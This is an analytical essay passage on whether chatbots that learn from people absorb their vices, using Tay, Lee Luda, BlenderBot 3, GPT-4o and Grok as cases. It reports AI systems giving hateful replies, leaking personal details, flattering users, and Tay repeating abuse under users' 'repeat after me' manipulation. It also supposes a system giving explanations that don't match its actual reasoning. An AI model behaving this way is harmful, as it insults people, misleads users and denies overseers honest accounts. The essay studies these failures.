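| Lee Luda | Retrieval from a response database | Private KakaoTalk messages | Insults to minorities; reported leaks of personal details | Scatter Lab discarded the database and model, then built a bot that composes its replies |
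| BlenderBot 3 | Earlier training and context at launch; training on user feedback later | Public text, web pages and the current chat; later also its own rated replies | Some antisemitic replies | Meta retrained the model and its safety classifier |
| GPT-4o | Training on user feedback, among other changes | The model's own replies, which users rated | Flattery | OpenAI changed the prompt, then restored the earlier version |
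| Grok, July 2025 | Conditioning on context | Posts on X, plus what the model already knew | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | xAI removed the instructions and added a check for hate speech |

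## Does learning from people mean learning their vices? The argument by premises

Many people concluded from Tay that a machine that learns from people will learn the worst of them. The Sociable put this conclusion in a headline, *How Microsoft's AI chatbot 'Tay' turned incestuous Nazi accurately reflects our society*. The Verge asked, in a report preserved in the AI Incident Database, how anyone could teach AI from public data "without incorporating the worst traits of humanity".

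Few of these writers set out their reasoning, but it seems to run like this:

1. The bots' abuse came from what people said.
2. Those people are a fair sample of the people a public bot will learn from.
3. A system built to reproduce what people say gets no signal that some of it is wrong.

Therefore, a bot that learns from interacting with people, without a separate standard for judging what it learns, picks up their vices along with everything else. The conclusion is roughly right, but all three premises need revision.

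### Did the abuse come from people?

People wrote most of the words that Tay and Luda used, but that doesn't prove the argument, which is about what the bots learned. When a user told Tay to repeat a slogan, Tay repeated it as a tape recorder would have. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) claims that users succeeded with techniques designed for humans, "such as indoctrination". An indoctrinated person still holds the belief after the teacher has left, but nobody has shown that the sentences users dictated to Tay had a similar lasting effect.

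Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Trust Tay's Trespasses* describes a more likely example of Tay learning from a user. A troll wrote to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the same accusation without the "probably". It isn't clear from the account whether Tay was still talking to that troll. If it was, conditioning on the conversation would explain the tweet. The conspiracy theory had also circulated online for years, so Tay could have picked it up from older posts.

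Some of Luda's replies, such as "I personally think so", may have been contemptuous only because of the questions they answered. A company could therefore delete every hateful remark from its data, and its chatbot could still give such replies.

A weaker version of the premise is safe enough. Some of the abuse, such as Luda's racial slur, probably did start with somebody's contempt.

### A fair sample of whom?

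The users who made Tay notorious were a self-selected group. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University complained that many news stories ignored this and that they described the bot as a mirror of online conversation, when a group had polluted it on purpose. Those users had an audience on /pol/ that found a tweet funnier the more appalling it was.

People also talk to bots differently than they talk to each other. Neff and Nagy cite a 2015 study by Hill, Ford and Farreras in which people regularly used swear words and sexual language with chatbots. Neff and Nagy also recount that users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA happily told it their deepest feelings and secrets. A record of chats with a bot may well contain more swearing and more confessions than ordinary conversation.

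The people who wrote Luda's sentences weren't writing for an audience and didn't know that a bot would use their messages. That makes private messages much better evidence of how people ordinarily talk, though the evidence is still limited because all the messages came from women in their twenties. Users had also provoked the replies that caused the scandal or picked them out to share, so those replies don't show how common contempt was even among those women.

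"Fair sample" could mean a fair sample of people in general, or only of those who turn up when a company puts a bot on a public network and the press writes about it. Tay's users may have been a good sample of the second group, and Meta also saw more abuse of BlenderBot 3 after the news coverage. But then the conclusion applies only to bots that learn from whoever turns up. Tay's users were a bad sample of people in general, and Luda's sources were a somewhat better one.

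A bot can pick up vices from its data whether or not the people who supplied the data are typical, so the argument doesn't require a fair sample. Go and colleagues found discriminatory remarks even in ordinary Korean messenger chats. The premise should be only that any large collection of ordinary talk will contain some contempt, and private messages are better evidence for this than anything that happened on Twitter.

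### Does the data show what is wrong?

Developers usually begin by training a model to make recorded replies more probable. Suppose the data contain 100 replies to an insult about Eastmere, the invented town from earlier, and that 60 people laughed while 40 objected. If the model gives laughing a probability of *q* and objecting a probability of 1 − *q*, training tries to maximize

$$60\log q + 40\log(1-q)$$

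which is highest at *q* = 0.6. The model will laugh about as often as people did. Nothing in the formula marks laughter as the wrong response, and if 60 people had objected, the model would have objected 60 percent of the time.

The way a company uses the model can make this worse. If the bot always sends the most probable reply, it responds with laughter every time, and users can't tell from its replies that the people in the data disagreed with one another.

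Still, 40 objections contain a lot of information about what people consider wrong. To predict that people will object to an insult and thank someone for a compliment, a model has to distinguish the two. The premise that the system gets no signal is therefore too strong, although this kind of training gives the model no instruction to prefer the objections.

*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) argues that Tay could associate patterns but that its algorithms couldn't give it "an epistemology", roughly a way of telling what is true from what people merely claim. That may be right about Tay, but avoiding abuse might require less. In the experiment that added 4chan posts to training data, researchers could steer a model away from toxic language, often more effectively when its training data contained more of it. But they had to choose which way to steer,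 and presumably someone could use the same method to make a model more abusive.

People's talk contains both vices and criticism of those vices, and a system that only reproduces the talk gives each the weight it has in the data. With the premises revised this way, the conclusion holds. Whether the bot should make a remark has to depend on something other than how often people make it.

### Two meanings of "values"

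That standard has to be normative. *Descriptive values* are what people say, do and reward, while *normative values* are what they ought to value, or would endorse on reflection. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that AI researchers use "values" for both. Researchers can study descriptive values by watching people, but observation alone can't establish what is right.

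In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, divides alignment into the technical problem of getting a system to follow values reliably and the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow. He mentions abusive chatbots as a real case of misalignment. He argues that people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices."

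Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could follow. The table applies them to the user who got Tay to post an antisemitic remark by starting the "repeat after me" game.

| What the system follows | Did Tay's post comply? |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user tells it to do | Yes, word for word |
| Expressed intentions: what the user means it to do | Yes |
| Revealed preferences: what the user's behavior suggests they prefer | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
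| Informed preferences: what the user would want if rational and informed | Possibly, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests: what is objectively good for people | Doubtful for the user, and no for the people he insulted |
| Values: what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | No by most people's standards, though perhaps yes by the user's own |

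Tay did what this user wanted in every observable sense. The post looks like a failure only if we count other people's interests or judge what the user wanted. The last row also shows why Gabriel asks whose values the system should follow.

Gabriel has two further objections to relying on preferences. Some preferences are malicious, as with Tay's users. Others are *adaptive*, meaning that people with few opportunities learn to want less than they deserve. Many women no longer bother to object to insults, so a bot that learned from their responses might treat insults as acceptable.

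Even finding out what people value, in the descriptive sense, is hard. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, observes that someone who chooses one reply over another may be expressing a moral conviction or a whim, going along with other people, misunderstanding the choice, or trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case. A user who got Tay to praise Hitler, for example, may have admired Hitler or just enjoyed embarrassing Microsoft.

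### From "it learned from humans" to "it learned human values"

The Sociable wrote that Tay's users had taught it "what humans actually say and think". Even if Tay did learn what some people said, concluding that it learned human values requires two more assumptions. The first is that people value whatever they say, which is false of someone typing a slogan as a joke. The second is that whatever people value is worth valuing.

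Kim and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with someone who reasons that because few people are honest, dishonesty is ethical. This is a form of what philosophers call the *naturalistic fallacy*, which here means drawing a conclusion about what people ought to do from factual premises alone.

Adding the premise "machines ought to reflect the values that people display" would make the reasoning valid, but the premise is bad because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim et al., 2018) also argues that people don't want all the values they see in others, so the demand that machines should have "our values" is self-defeating.

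The 2018 paper calls alignment *mimetic* if it imitates what people do and *anchored* if it ties a machine's behavior to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in a few familiar cases, such as lying to a murderer.

Tay is a poor example of the naturalistic fallacy, though both papers use it as one. They assume that Tay learned its abuse from Twitter, which nobody has established. Microsoft also never argued that whatever Twitter users say must be right, and its filters suggest that it didn't think so. A company can build a bot that imitates people for entertainment without holding any theory of ethics. A better example would be a company that treats users' approval as proof that a reply was good, a risk that ChatGPT's flattery made obvious.

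### Tay as a mirror

The day after Tay's launch, Loukides (2016) argued in *Learning from Tay* that AI is "our own intelligence (or lack thereof) amplified". On this view, people who recoil from Tay are recoiling from themselves.

Loukides is most persuasive about hidden prejudice. In 2015, Google Photos labeled a Black couple as gorillas. He guessed that the software had learned from many pictures of white people and few of Black people, perhaps because Google Photos had fewer Black users. This could happen without anyone at Google holding racist views. His argument fits Luda better than Tay, because friends who complain to each other about foreigners often don't notice that they are being hateful. The same words look much worse when a chatbot sends them to a stranger, so the bot can show people how they really talk.

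Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used the same image in TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's Tay AI bot went wrong*. He called the result predictable because a system designed to learn from its users becomes "a reflection of their behavior". But he also said that people have to explicitly teach such a system what is inappropriate, as they do with children. That amounts to asking for a separate standard, so his remark doesn't support the view that Tay's abuse was inevitable.

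Yampolskiy compared Tay with IBM's Watson, which began to swear after learning from Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. People at IBM had chosen that website, so Watson's swearing was weak evidence of what people in general are like. In the same article, Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI compared Tay to a parrot that picks up bad words in a seedy bar. The parrot's words are decent evidence of how people talk in the bar, but not in the rest of the town.

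New America called Tay a mirror of sorts, but a "profoundly mediated" one, and quoted Caroline Sinders's view that a bot's ability to learn racism is a design flaw. Microsoft chose the network, the filters and the command that made Tay repeat things. Trolls and reporters then chose which of its tweets most people saw. The mirror comparison doesn't fit the Google error well either, since a mirror doesn't need many examples of Black faces to reflect one correctly.

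TriplePundit argued that nobody could fairly judge Microsoft's developers, because many Twitter users are jerks who had programmed Tay to be one too. But if Microsoft knew that many Twitter users were jerks, it had more reason to be careful.

XiaoIce's developers avoided a collapse like Tay's without having to improve human nature first. Loukides was therefore too pessimistic when he concluded that AI could do better than Tay only if people themselves became better.

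### A bot trained only on courteous people

Suppose a company trains a bot only on people who are never rude. Something similar happened with a robotic wheelchair that Johnson and Kuipers built, which both papers by Kim and colleagues discuss. The wheelchair learned to move through crowds by observing pedestrians, and it kept to the right because they did. Kim and colleagues joke that the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

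The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had given it good examples. Kim and colleagues argue that if people screen the data for bad behavior, the resulting norms come from the trainers' ethical principles, which the trainers ought to state and defend. The same applies to the courteous bot, because somebody at the company has to decide who counts as courteous and can't learn that from how often people behave in each way.

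Courtesy is also the wrong standard for much of what went wrong with Luda. Someone can write, "I'm sure they're lovely, but I wouldn't want my daughter to marry a man from Eastmere", without using a rude word. The friends in the Korean messenger chats could be polite to each other while insulting people who weren't there. A company that selected its data for politeness between speakers might have ended up with a chatbot much like Luda.

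The company could instead try to make its users more courteous. Raicu (2022), in *Learning from Tay's Encounter with Social Media*, asks whether a social network designed to encourage virtue would have changed the outcome for Tay, and whether such a design would be paternalistic. She suggests it might only be the reverse of the paternalism already built into social media, which also shapes users' habits. But redesigning a network affects everyone who uses it, so the company would need a much stronger justification for that than for selecting data, which limits only what a bot learns.

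### A bot trained only on corrections

A more promising bot would learn only from what people say when they correct each other, such as "Don't call her that" and "You should apologize". It would learn both what people do and what they condemn, so it might reply to an insult with an objection, where an ordinary model would often reply with laughter.

But people also correct each other for bad reasons. A father tells his son not to play with children from Eastmere. Someone tells a boy not to cry, and someone on /pol/ tells a newcomer to stop being so sensitive. These corrections are evidence of what people condemn, which may differ from what deserves condemnation. If the company keeps "Don't call her that" and deletes the father's advice, it has again used a standard that it didn't get from the data.

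Relying on experts doesn't avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues describe a system by Anderson and Anderson that derived principles from the judgments of professional ethicists. They object that ethicists disagree, and that studies have found ethicists' intuitions to be much like everyone else's. Checking whether the experts were right would require principles that didn't come from them.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a current method that resembles the corrections bot. It collects people's justifications for preferring one answer to another and has a language model combine them into a single principle. This improves on collecting votes because other people can examine a reason and reject it. The method also instructs the model to capture the general idea and leave out contextual details, which could hide a disagreement. "Don't insult people" and "Don't insult people who haven't earned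 it" might both become "Be respectful", and the bot would still have to decide how to treat someone its users think has earned an insult.

The corrections bot has one important advantage over the courteous one because its data contain the standards people use to criticize others' behavior, and sometimes their own. A separate standard for judging behavior can therefore come from people.

### Does it follow that human values can't guide AI?

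The episodes with Tay and Luda show that copying what people say is a bad way to decide what a bot should say. They concern descriptive values, so they leave open whether people can work out better standards by thinking about it. Everyone who condemned Tay's praise of Hitler was already using such a human standard. The argument that human values cannot guide AI at all, because AI trained on human behavior picks up human vices, therefore confuses the two meanings of "values".

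Kim and colleagues give an example of a standard that no survey would produce. A man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with the same reasons stole, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it. He therefore can't consistently believe that his reasons justify the theft for anyone who has them. The standard comes from reasoning about action, but applying it requires facts about shops, which observation can supply. The standard probably isn't enough for a chatbot, since a bigot might be content for everyone to insult Eastmere.

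A better argument for the stronger conclusion is that if people can't agree about what is right, it is unclear which human values a system should follow. Gabriel replies that people don't have to agree on a complete moral theory. Those with different religions and philosophies may accept the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. He also considers the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they came from Eastmere would have good reason to reject a bot that called people from there vermin.

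This works better for gross abuse than for harder questions. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America were underrepresented. He thinks talk of a worldwide consensus may be premature. But people can disagree about hard cases and still rule out easy ones, including most of Tay's notorious tweets.

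Spizzirri makes a more radical objection, that no fixed set of values is enough to keep increasingly capable and independent systems aligned. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no formula can rank them correctly. He adds that AI may change what a value means. For example, a system that learned to be "transparent" by giving clear explanations might later give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer.

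Spizzirri objects to specifications that nobody revises any longer. This is a much narrower claim than saying that human values can't guide AI. He allows that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed method must fail. His objection gives a company a reason to keep revising its rules for a chatbot, and people would have to use their own values to revise them.

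*Against Coercion* (2026) considers a possibility that would give human values a smaller role. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and a future AI is a moral agent that can discover them, the AI would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. The paper compares this to a correct mathematical proof, which humans and extraterrestrials would both accept.

Both conditions are highly uncertain, and Tay gives no evidence for either. Even if they held, people would still have to decide whether to trust the machine's conclusions. Gabriel points out that someone who found the true moral theory might still be unable to persuade others by evidence and reason, and that building the theory into powerful technology could then become a form of domination. An AI that claimed to have discovered moral truth would face the same difficulty, and people could judge the claim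 only by their own values.
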